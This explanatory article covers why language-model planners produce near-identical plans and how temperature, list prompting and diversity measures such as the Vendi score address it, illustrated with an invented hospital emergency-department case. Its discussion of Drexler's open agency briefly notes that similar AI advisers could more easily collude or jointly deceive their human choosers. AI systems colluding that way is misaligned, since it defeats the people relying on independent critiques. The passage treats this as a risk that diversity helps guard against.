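# Techniques for deliberately diversifying AI planners and how far they work

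## What AI planners are and why their plans come out alike

An AI planner is an AI system asked to draft a plan, meaning a course of action for reaching a stated goal. It is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often ask for several plans so they can compare them. These plans make up the option set, and the evaluator is the person or AI system that scores them or chooses one. Even a careful evaluator can choose only from the plans in the option set.

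The following example is invented and recurs throughout. A hospital must cut waiting times in its emergency department, and its managers ask a language model five times for a plan. The drafts are titled Rapid Front-Door Assessment, Smart Patient Streaming, the Express Care Pathway, Acuity-Led Intake and Flow First. One opens with a paragraph on dignity, another with a table of targets. But in all five, a senior nurse sorts patients at the door, minor injuries go down a fast lane, and a screen shows the current wait. None of them changes anything on the wards upstairs, where late discharges keep beds full until late afternoon. They also don't move staff to the hours when most patients arrive, or open an evening clinic with local doctors. The five drafts are the same plan in different words, so if the wards are the real bottleneck, all five will fail for the same reason.

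### Why the drafts need to differ

Eric Drexler's proposal for safer AI, the open agency, splits planning and action into separate roles, whereas much thinking about advanced AI assumes a single agent that forms its own plans, perhaps in secret, and carries them out. In an open agency, generative models draft diverse plans on request, and independent critics compare the drafts and help select one. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget and a schedule, while monitoring systems report back so that people can revise the plan. One large model could in principle fill any or all of these roles.

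His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, leaves the choice of plan to humans, with competing AI advisers to point out problems. It favors variety because several different systems that propose alternatives should give better and more reliable answers and should find it harder to collude. He lists similarity between systems, for instance in their histories and objectives, among the conditions that make joint deception easier.

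Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, draw on research about scientific communities to argue that diverse groups search more of the possible solutions and settle less quickly on a wrong one. In their example, an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers, and research on bacteria almost stopped, but a few dissenters carried on and were eventually proved right. The analogy is limited because scientists test rival ideas against evidence for decades, while hospital managers may pick from five drafts in an afternoon. The managers therefore get the wider search but little of the later correction.

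All these benefits depend on drafts that differ in substance. The way language models work gives some reason to doubt that they will, though Drexler more or less assumed it when he described generating diverse plans as a natural task for generative models.

### How a language model arrives at a plan

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draw is random and each token changes the probabilities of those that follow, a second run can produce a different plan. But if nearly all the likely openings lead to a triage plan, five runs will probably produce five triage plans.

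The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting base model gives high probability to whatever usually comes next in similar text. If most published advice on emergency departments recommends better triage, most of the model's continuations will recommend it too.

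Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and suit human preferences. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next and raises the probability of answers that raters ranked above others. People tend to prefer familiar text (typicality bias), so this stage favors it. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers according to a score.

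Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers even when the scores are fair. Suppose a triage plan earns a reward of 0.8 and an evening clinic 0.7. A model that maximises its average reward should draft the triage plan every time, since the clinic, though nearly as good, only lowers the average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to this objective. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, so that training maximises:

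average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is the earlier model and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(reward/β). If the earlier model drafted triage plans three times as often as clinic plans and β is 0.05, the 0.1 difference in reward multiplies that ratio by e², about 7.4, so the new model drafts triage plans about 22 times as often. With equal rewards, the ratio would have stayed at three to one. The penalty therefore preserves some of the earlier model's variety but adds none. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a compatible result for planning tasks, where variety keeps falling unless the penalty is used, but the penalty reduces training accuracy somewhat.

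Researchers call the outcome mode collapse, a model's tendency to give the same few answers where many would do.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the main reference on mode collapse across many models. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots, about 15% of which asked for brainstorming or ideas. To test similarity, they ran 100 of these prompts 50 times each on more than 70 models, 25 of which the main paper covers in detail. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, at 1.0. They then used another model to turn every answer into a list of numbers and computed the embedding similarity of each pair. This measures how close two texts are, and a score of 1 means that their lists point in the same direction.

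When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies also gave similar answers. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81. Some answers matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two models in Alibaba's Qwen series both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

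Researchers disagree about how much a similarity score of 0.8 proves. Jiang and colleagues compared it only with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, and they collected no human answers to the same prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to the same prompt by idea. Pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. So a good part of the score comes from answering the same question in the same register. An effect still remains, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

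Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison with people in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models wrote roughly four times as much as the people did. But length does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and counted shared strings of letters, a single model still repeated itself far more than people repeated one another. The gap between models and people looks real, but much smaller than a comparison of 0.8 with 0.1 would suggest.

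There is less evidence on plans than on metaphors and mottos. Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* summarises the closest research, which found that leading models chose the same fashionable business strategies almost regardless of context. According to Rogelberg's *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026), the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. Each simulation forced a choice between two courses, such as automating jobs or using technology to support the people who do them. Rewording the question often made little difference. Choosing between two options is very different from drafting a hospital plan, and a shared answer may sometimes be the right one. But if the advice hardly changes from one company to the next, a hospital has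 little reason to expect five drafts that respond to conditions on its own wards.

### Where in training the variety goes

Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but the possible causes they list include pre-training data, post-training and memorisation. They suggest that models from different companies may be alike because the companies share data pipelines or train on text that other models wrote, but the companies keep the details of their training private. Later researchers have learned more about the cause by using open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training.

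*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed one such model, Olmo 3, through two standard lines of post-training and tested it on 15 tasks. The finished models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety of meaning. In the line that learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62%. The line with broader data lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference training. Variety of wording, however, rose in the two-teacher line's story writing, from 0.23 to 0.80 on the researchers' scale, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The five hospital drafts show the same pattern. Some of the lost variety is no loss to the user, because post-training also removes wrong answers, which count as variety.

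These figures seem to show that post-training makes outputs more alike. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that it mostly brings out favourites that the base model already had. They had base models complete a metaphor about time. With a bare prompt the completions varied widely, and included rubber bands and worms. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might begin, 87% of the completions from one base model, Llama 3.1, compared time to a river. When the researchers added a single example comparing time to a sandwich to the fine-tuning data, the model still wrote about rivers. A single example of a comparison that the model already favoured made that comparison even more frequent. Five to seven copies of an implausible example were enough to make the model adopt it. The work covers five metaphor topics, with fine-tuning on one fairly small model,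 so its findings are only suggestive for plans.

Models favour certain answers more than word frequency would predict. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. When told to pick any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The leading answer in a category took 63% of responses on average, compared with the 12% expected if models drew from the answers on offer in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text. In the open models that Parikh could follow through successive training stages, responses shifted most towards the shared answers during supervised fine-tuning, although the base models already ranked many of those answers first among the likely candidates. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues but does not explain why a particular answer becomes the favourite.

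If pre-training makes some plans more likely and post-training strengthens that tendency, a model may still be able to produce less usual plans at low probability, and the techniques for diversifying planners are different ways of drawing them out. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more frequent. Asking for several plans in one reply lets the model write each new plan with the earlier ones in its context. A persona prompt tells the model to take the point of view of a described person, such as a night-shift nurse or a finance director. A devil's advocate is a planner or critic told to argue against the leading plan, whatever its own assessment. Quality-diversity search divides plans into categories, by cost for example, and keeps the best one found in each. Mixing models with different makers, data or architectures is meant to produce differences that a single model may not, though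 different models often make mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors).

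## Choosing what should differ and measuring it

As the five triage plans show, drafts can differ without giving managers any more choice. So someone has to decide how the options should differ before picking a technique.

In the invented hospital case, plans can differ in wording or in the actions they list. They can shorten waits through different causal routes, such as treating minor injuries faster or freeing beds upstairs so that admitted patients leave the department sooner. They can also rest on different assumptions about where the delay arises, fail in different ways, or burden different people. For example, an evening clinic would require local doctors to work evenings, while a new rota would require the department's nurses to do so.

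Plans that differ in one of these ways may not differ in another. Adding a second triage nurse and speeding up registration are different actions, but both would fail if the wards were the bottleneck.

Some researchers define what counts as different before they measure it. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses a language model to compare sets of answers to the same problem. The model is instructed to count answers as different only if their core methods differ, and to ignore wording, formatting and length. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) grade the difference between two programs that solve the same problem. They call the difference strong if the programs take different general approaches, medium if they share an approach but use different techniques, and weak if they differ only in how they store data.

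Scenario planning is a closer model for a hospital. Analysts write a few stories about possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for each. They want the stories to differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case, so they first choose the drivers, the factors that distinguish one future from another. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates the method with a simplified version of a 1972 exercise at the oil company Shell. The drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel holds together and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, which gives four possible outcomes. Many chains of events could lead to each one. Hospital managers could use as their drivers where the delay arises and who bears the cost.

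### When the chooser's preferences are unknown

Managers can't always say in advance what matters to them. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), Nguyen, Do and colleagues argue that this is a reason to generate varied plans, because a varied set is more likely to contain one close to what the manager wants.

Their argument rests on a small calculation. Suppose the chooser ranks five plans, with two tied for first, two tied for second and one last. A planner that offers two plans of equal rank has a 50% chance of including a favourite. If the two plans differ in rank, the chance is 75%. But two plans picked at random include a favourite 70% of the time, so in this example offering plans of different rank is much better than offering plans of equal rank, but only slightly better than picking at random.

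The planner has no access to the ranks, so Nguyen and colleagues assume that plans with different parts are less likely to be equally liked. That assumption seems reasonable for a triage plan and an evening clinic, but doubtful for two triage plans with different screen suppliers.

A planner that knows a little about the chooser's preferences can offer more useful variety. In another of their examples, the chooser wants a plan that is quick and cheap but hasn't said how much each matters. Three of the seven plans are enough. One takes 4 units of time and costs 25, another takes 7 and costs 15, and the third takes 12 and costs 5. Whatever weight the chooser gives to time against cost, one of these three has the lowest weighted total. The other four add variety but no benefit, as long as the chooser does weigh plans this way.

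### Distances between plans

Measures of distance between plans come from classical AI planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Programmers write out what each action requires and what it changes, so they can compare two plans part by part. The simplest comparison uses shared actions:

distance(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

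The Jaccard distance between plans p and q is 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|, where A(p) is the set of actions in plan p. The fraction is the number of actions that both plans contain divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The distance is 0 for plans with the same actions and 1 for plans with none in common. If one plan has actions 1, 2 and 3 and another has 1, 2 and 4, they share two of four distinct actions, so the distance is 0.5.

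The same formula works for causal links. A causal link joins an action that creates a condition to a later action that needs it, as when an early discharge frees the bed needed to admit an emergency patient. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the two plans above are 4/7 (about 0.57) apart on causal links, slightly more than on actions.

State distance compares what is true in the world after each step of two plans and averages the differences. Another pair of plans in the same example has no actions in common, so its action distance is 1, but the plans pass through some of the same states. Their state distance is 0.72 if the longer plan's extra steps count as wholly different, and 0.5 if the states after those steps are compared with the shorter plan's final state.

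Comparing plans by their actions requires only the plans themselves. Comparing them by the states they produce requires some way of simulating the plans, but it works even when the plans are in quite different formats. Comparing them by their causal links requires a model of how the domain works, which for a hospital means knowing how beds, staff and patients affect one another.

Measuring similarity by shared actions can make similar plans look different and different plans look the same. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) shows both errors with plans for moving crates between depots. Two 15-step plans are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. Nine of the steps mention the truck, so the plans share only 6 of 24 distinct actions and their similarity is 0.25. Another two plans have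 a similarity of 1 because they contain the same actions, but the researchers consider them different because they deliver the crates in a different order.

To score a whole set of plans, researchers have to combine the distances between its pairs. One way is to take the smallest distance. Nguyen and colleagues search for a given number of plans that are all at least a chosen distance from each other. Another way is to add up the distances. If two of three plans are identical and the third shares nothing with them, the distances are 0, 1 and 1, so the sum is 2 and the smallest is 0. Three plans that are all 0.6 apart have a sum of only 1.8, but a smallest distance of 0.6. The sum therefore favours the set with a duplicate, which is the wrong choice for managers who want three real options.

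Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Planning*, found a similar problem with plans for planetary rovers that collect soil, rock and images. The user in their example cares how many rovers a plan uses and in what order it collects the samples. They compared two sets of three plans using summed distances, scaled from 0 to 1. The first set scored higher on actions (0.81 against 0.55) and states (0.47 against 0.29), but it covered only two combinations of rover number and order, while the second set covered three.

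They propose counting those combinations instead. The user chooses descriptors, which are features such as a cost band that determine a plan's category, and the set's variety is the number of different categories it covers. The categories also show why two plans differ, which a distance of 0.55 does not. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to sort land-use plans for the Scottish town of St Andrews by how sustainable they are and how mixed their land use is. A town planner can then see that two highly sustainable plans differ in land use, one with a fairly high mix and the other with a below-average mix.

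### Embeddings and the Vendi score

Language models write plans in prose, and turning prose into lists of actions takes work. Most researchers who study the variety of their output therefore start from embeddings. A common score is the average distance between pairs, where distance is 1 minus embedding similarity:

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × the sum of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

N is the number of texts, so five plans give ten pairs. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies this formula to groups of 50 research ideas.

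The average distance between plans is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Suppose a large set contains several equally common kinds of plan that have nothing in common with each other. The average distance is about 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, so each doubling of the number of kinds raises the score by less than the one before.

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) measure the diversity of a set with an idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. The Vendi score is the effective number of different items in the set, ranging from 1, when all the items are alike, to n, when all n are completely different.

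To calculate it for n plans, put their similarities in a table with one row and one column per plan, with 1s on the diagonal because each plan is identical to itself. Divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. These are n numbers, written λ, that add up to 1 and describe how the set's variety is spread over independent directions. If one eigenvalue is close to 1, the plans are nearly all the same. The score is:

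Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If each pair among three plans has a similarity of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.867, and the other two are each (1 − 0.8) / 3, or 0.067. The sum −Σ λ ln λ is 0.485, and exp(0.485) is 1.62, so the three plans count as about 1.6 different plans.

The Vendi score also depends on how evenly the kinds of plan are represented. Nine identical triage plans and one completely different ward plan score only about 1.4, although the managers have two real options. The low score is misleading for an option set, because one good alternative may be all the evaluator needs.

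In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 diversity measures. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed in the number of categories, in how evenly the items were spread over them, or in how far apart the categories were, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score's average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.77. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as points in a network, reached 0.88. Average pairwise distance did worse than both, and they advise against using it. No measure responded to only one of the three properties. The test covered single sentences in very large collections, so the measures may rank differently on a set of five long plans.

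A Vendi score also isn't an absolute count, because the result depends on what is measured and how. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examines 73 websites that people built with AI coding tools. A version of the Vendi score that gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues put the effective number of designs at 12.0. Sorting the same sites into types gave 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula. Measuring only the top part of each page raised the Vendi figure to as much as 16.3.

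Mathematically better measures exist. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) constructs two that have every property it lists as desirable, but both are NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast as the set grows. This is a serious obstacle when comparing 10,000 texts, but it hardly matters for five plans. A bigger problem for option sets is the similarity figure used in the calculation. Friedman and Dieng leave the choice of similarity function to the user, and they recommend measuring quality separately alongside the score, because a set of bad plans can be very diverse.

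### Do embeddings measure ideas or wording?

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, argue that embeddings depend too much on wording. In an experiment where people and models proposed ideas for fitness products, one person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day and named four kinds. The similarity between these nearly identical ideas was only 0.37. A model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, and the similarity between these different products was 0.71, largely because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and an app. Since people tend to vary their wording more than a model does, even when the idea is the same, a comparison based on embeddings can exaggerate the difference in variety between their ideas.

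The fruit example is convincing. The other is less clear, because a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope have a lot in common, and a company that wanted varied products might well treat them as one idea.

Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared essays by people and by language models on the same topics, using one embedding model for meaning and another for style. The average distance in meaning was practically the same, 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but in style it was 0.348 for people and only 0.089 for models. The range of topics probably accounts for much of the variety in meaning in both groups. Still, the result shows that two groups of texts can differ greatly in variety of style and hardly at all in variety of meaning. With an embedding that mixes the two, a difference in style could easily be mistaken for a difference in meaning.

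Deng and colleagues replaced embeddings with categories. They sorted each idea on three dimensions (the fitness goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form it took), with 28 categories in all. They then counted the categories and the different three-part combinations that a set of ideas covered, and calculated the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differed. For example, a coaching subscription for endurance and a piece of smart equipment for strength might both meet a need for progress. Together they cover five categories and two combinations, and they differ on two of the three dimensions.

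They report that the gap in variety between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o was roughly two to three times as large on an embedding measure as on these category measures. To put the measures on one scale, they divided each gap by how much the scores varied from one sample to another. The scaled gap was between 5.0 and 6.8 on the category measures and 16.4 on the embedding measure, which compares each idea with the average of all the others. But another embedding measure, which groups ideas with a similarity above 0.8 and counts the groups, gave 4.6, less than any of the category measures. The researchers say the comparison does not establish how much embeddings inflate the gap. People were still more varied than the default model on all five measures.

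Category measures also depend on judgement. A language model drafted the categories, the researchers revised them, and another model assigned the labels. When the researchers repeated the labelling with a different model, the two models agreed on 77% of labels. Categories can also miss differences that their designers didn't think of.

The choice of measure can change the result, so researchers have a reason to choose before they see the data. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a study of stories that people wrote with AI, specified a set of measures in advance, on the view that no single measure captures diversity. The set included one embedding model intended mainly for style and several measures of shared wording.

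### Three measures of the hospital plans

The choice matters just as much for a small option set. If every pair of the five hospital drafts has an embedding similarity of 0.8 (an invented figure), the largest eigenvalue is 0.84, the other four are 0.04 each, and the Vendi score is 1.9.

Suppose we compare the drafts by their actions, and an assistant lists three for each draft in that draft's own words. The screen has the same name in all five drafts, but the senior nurse at the door and the fast lane each have a different name in every draft. The nurse, for example, is a "rapid assessment nurse" in one and a "streaming nurse" in another. Any two drafts then list five distinct names between them and share only one, so the average distance is 0.8. As in the truck problem, only the names differ, and the distance drops to 0 if the assistant first gives the same action the same name throughout.

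The managers categorize plans by a single descriptor, the part of the problem that a plan addresses. This can be sorting at the door, beds on the wards, staff hours or the number of people who arrive. All five drafts address sorting at the door.

Suppose the managers keep one triage draft and replace the other four. The new plans discharge ward patients before noon, move staff to the busiest hours, open an evening clinic, and send paramedics to treat people at home. Each includes the screen and two actions of its own. The model writes all five to a strict template, with the same headings and stock phrases, and the similarity between pairs rises to 0.85.

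| Measure | Five triage drafts | Mixed set in one template |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score from embeddings | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Average action distance, original names | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average action distance, matching names | 0 | 0.8 |
| Categories covered, out of 4 | 1 | 4 |

The triage drafts are more varied by the Vendi score. The action distance with the original names doesn't distinguish the two sets, and the mixed set is clearly more varied by the other two measures. For managers who worry that they have misjudged the bottleneck, the categories are the best measure, because only they are defined by the bottleneck. But the categories only help if someone has already thought of the wards as a possible cause. If they had been three kinds of triage, the mixed set would have looked no better than the original.

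### Which people to compare with

A score of 1.9 or 4 doesn't show how much variety is reasonable to expect. To estimate that, researchers establish a human baseline by giving people the same task and measuring how much their answers vary. The baseline depends heavily on which people they ask and whether those people work alone.

Deng and colleagues recruited people online to work alone and propose ten fitness products each, and kept the answers of 99. They also ran GPT-4o 99 times on the same task. When they repeatedly drew ten people or ten runs and pooled their ideas, ten people covered 59 combinations of categories on average and ten runs covered 40.

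One person, however, was no more varied than one run. Both added about one new category per idea. A group of people was more varied than a group of runs because people's first ideas differed more. The first ideas of ten people covered 9.0 combinations on average, compared with 6.0 for ten runs. First ideas from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were less varied than GPT-4o's. Ten runs covered 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people.

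A hospital would be more likely to ask a team or an expert than a crowd of strangers. Abdelwahed and colleagues write in *Polyscene* that a scenario workshop typically produces three to five stories, and that its members may concentrate on familiar futures or stay close to the first assumption they hear. Experts may be even narrower. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that experts are particularly prone to fixation, the tendency to stick with familiar kinds of solutions, because deep knowledge makes their thinking less flexible. A team or an expert is therefore probably an easier baseline to match on variety, but either is likely to produce more workable plans than strangers with no inside experience of an emergency department.

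Comparing models with people working separately is the more demanding test. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan used pools of correct solutions that programmers had submitted to online coding sites as the baseline. The human pools had an average Vendi score of 14.27. The best of 24 models scored 4.84, even though the researchers sampled almost twice as many solutions from each model as the human pools contained. Pool size matters in any such comparison because a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of items, so a larger pool has more room for variety.

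With a baseline in place, researchers can express a technique's effect as the gap closed:

gap closed = (variety with the technique − default variety) / (human baseline − default variety)

For groups of ten in the fitness experiment, the default was 39.5 combinations and the human baseline was 59.2, so a technique that reached 49.4 would close half the gap. If the baseline were one person, there would be almost no gap to close. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. Based on the results Deng and colleagues report for all 99 people and 99 runs, one way of assigning personas closed 98% of the gap on one embedding measure and 34% on another.

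## Raising the temperature or asking for several plans at once

The simplest techniques change only how someone runs or prompts the model. One is to raise the temperature and run the same prompt several times. Another is to ask for several plans in one conversation.

### What the temperature does

The temperature, T, changes the probability of every token before the software draws one:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

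A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 make the likely tokens more likely. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together but keep them in the same order.

Suppose that in the invented hospital case a single token determines which strategy a plan will follow. The model gives a 90% probability to better triage, 8% to earlier discharges from the wards and 2% to an evening clinic. A temperature of 1.5 raises each probability to the power of 2/3, which gives 0.932, 0.186 and 0.074. Dividing these by their sum, 1.192, gives new probabilities of 78%, 16% and 6%. The chance that five separate drafts are all triage plans drops from 59% to 29%, but the average number of different strategies among the five rises only from 1.4 to 1.8.

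Even that is optimistic, because the strategy rarely depends on one token, and the temperature acts just as strongly on the hundreds of tokens that only affect wording. Raising the temperature also makes bad tokens more likely. If one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the other 0.1% equally, a temperature of 1.5 raises the combined probability of the unsuitable tokens to 18%, even though each one is still very unlikely.

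As temperature rises, long plans degrade before short answers do because they give errors more chances to occur. If each token has a 0.002 chance of introducing an error, a 100-token answer has an 82% chance of containing none. For a 1,000-token plan, the chance is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%, so a set of five would contain less than one intact plan on average. This slightly overstates the damage, since a model can sometimes recover from an odd word, but a temperature that works for slogans may still be too high for a long plan.

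Software can limit the damage by discarding unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p drops any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. Users don't always control these settings, and some 2026 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, don't offer a temperature setting.

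### Why higher temperatures recover so little

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 language models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and traced the problem to the models' probabilities rather than the sampling method. To find which tokens could lead to a sensible text, they tried many possible next tokens, had the model finish each text with its most likely words, and used another model to judge the results.

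They describe two failures of calibration. The first is that models don't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones. The two kinds mix far down the ranking, so a strict cut-off loses good alternatives and a loose one lets in nonsense. Larger models did only slightly better.

The second concerns the shape of the probability distribution. Even when the model ranks valid tokens above bad ones, a few valid tokens hold most of the probability, and the other valid ones have little more than the long tail of bad tokens. When asked to name a random city, for example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Raising the temperature takes probability away from the favourites, but much of it goes to the bad tokens in the tail.

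To see how much variety is lost to the ordering problem, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a filter that let through only tokens already labelled valid, and applied it to two tokens of each text. On an embedding measure of diversity, the texts scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cut-off and 0.25 for no cut-off. The scores varied a good deal, so the gaps are only suggestive. Still, filtering just two tokens made a visible difference, which fits the idea that an early choice can change the direction of a whole text.

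They also prove a result about text length, assuming that the valid tokens rank first and that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If the model must almost never produce an invalid text, the share of valid texts it effectively uses at least halves at each point with more than one valid continuation, so after ten such points it is below a thousandth. Managers who need five good plans don't need a large share of all possible plans, but the share that remains consists mostly of plans to which the model gives the highest probabilities.

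Raising the temperature enough can produce the right amount of variety but not the right kind. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took openings from the training data of open models and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. Their main measure is related to the Vendi score but excludes the variety already present in the openings. For OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the real continuations had an effective number of 339, compared with 297 for the model's continuations under ordinary sampling.

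A temperature of about 1.9 closed this gap. However, about 7% of the resulting text fell outside the estimated range of the real continuations, and the generated text was less probable than the real text under a separate language model. These figures don't carry over to hospital plans, because the continuations were only a few tokens long and the model was small and had no post-training. The warning about measurement still applies, because the high-temperature text would have looked like a success if judged only by a diversity score.

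Wu and Farnia propose drawing ten continuations for each opening and giving more weight to the under-represented ones. Only about 2% of the weight then fell outside the range of the real text. But the effective number rose by only 3%, and weighting can't add an answer the model never drafted.

Errors are easier to count in puzzles with known solutions. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave open-weight models puzzles that match five items one-to-one with five values. A list of exclusions, such as "E1 is not in V2", leaves two, four or six correct solutions. They ran each puzzle 32 times and measured breadth, which is the effective number of solutions among a model's valid answers divided by the number of correct solutions.

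Hou and Tang found that raising the temperature by 0.25 added only 2 to 7 percentage points of breadth in the three models they tested most closely. Raising it by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 points for a version of OLMo and by 91 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but didn't change it for Qwen3-1.7B. Hou and Tang suggest that Qwen's sampling cut-offs may explain the difference, since it sampled from at most the 20 most likely tokens, while the other two models sampled from the whole vocabulary.

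When the researchers combined the min-p cut-off with the highest temperature that kept validity nearly intact, the three models' breadth rose by only about 1 to 4 points. So there may be no setting that keeps answers valid and also makes them much more varied, at least for problems where one wrong step spoils the answer.

Another idea is to use high randomness at the start, while the direction of a text is still open, and less afterwards. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) tried this in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, lowering the temperature from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. They also tried constant temperatures, different values of top-p and different prompts, mostly on book reviews. None of this was enough to restore the variety of the human-written reviews. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer results give little reason to be more optimistic about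 temperature.

### Lists, further requests and revision

Running a prompt five times gives five independent draws, each of which favours the same plan. When a model lists several plans in one response, the second plan depends on the first. If the request was for different plans and the first is about triage, the second is less likely to be about triage too. A list that never repeated a strategy would cover the three strategies above in three plans. Real lists do less well because a model can present the same plan under a new name.

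Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, took prompts from real chatbot conversations and asked 18 open-weight models for one answer, two different answers, or all the answers they could think of. They repeated each request until they had 50 answers per prompt from each model. Another model scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. Coverage is the total quality of the different answers in a set, as a share of the highest possible total. The table gives the averages when a model is picked at random for each prompt.

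| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers in one reply doubled the number of different answers, but their average quality fell. Quality also declined as the list went on. In a separate set of prompts, answers in long lists were about a third as long as answers requested one at a time. The shorter length hardly matters for a book title, but a hospital plan cut to a third of its length may omit its costs, staffing and timetable.

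In the second procedure, the user asks for one plan, reads it, and then asks for one unlike it, repeating as often as needed. Each plan has its own reply, so there is room for detail. The user can also name the feature that must change, for example by asking for a plan that does not touch the front door of the department.

Hou and Tang tested a general version of this request, asking four models for "a different solution" that still satisfied every constraint. After two turns, the conversations had covered 56% to 61% of the correct solutions to the value puzzles and 60% to 75% of those to logic puzzles about who lives in which house. Every model covered more solutions this way than in two separate runs.

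The wording of the follow-up probably matters. In another experiment, the researchers left an earlier answer in the conversation and had OLMo solve the puzzle again, without asking for a different solution. OLMo gave the earlier answer 15 to 33 points more often than in a fresh conversation. A manager who types "try again" under a triage plan may therefore get less variety than one who starts a new chat.

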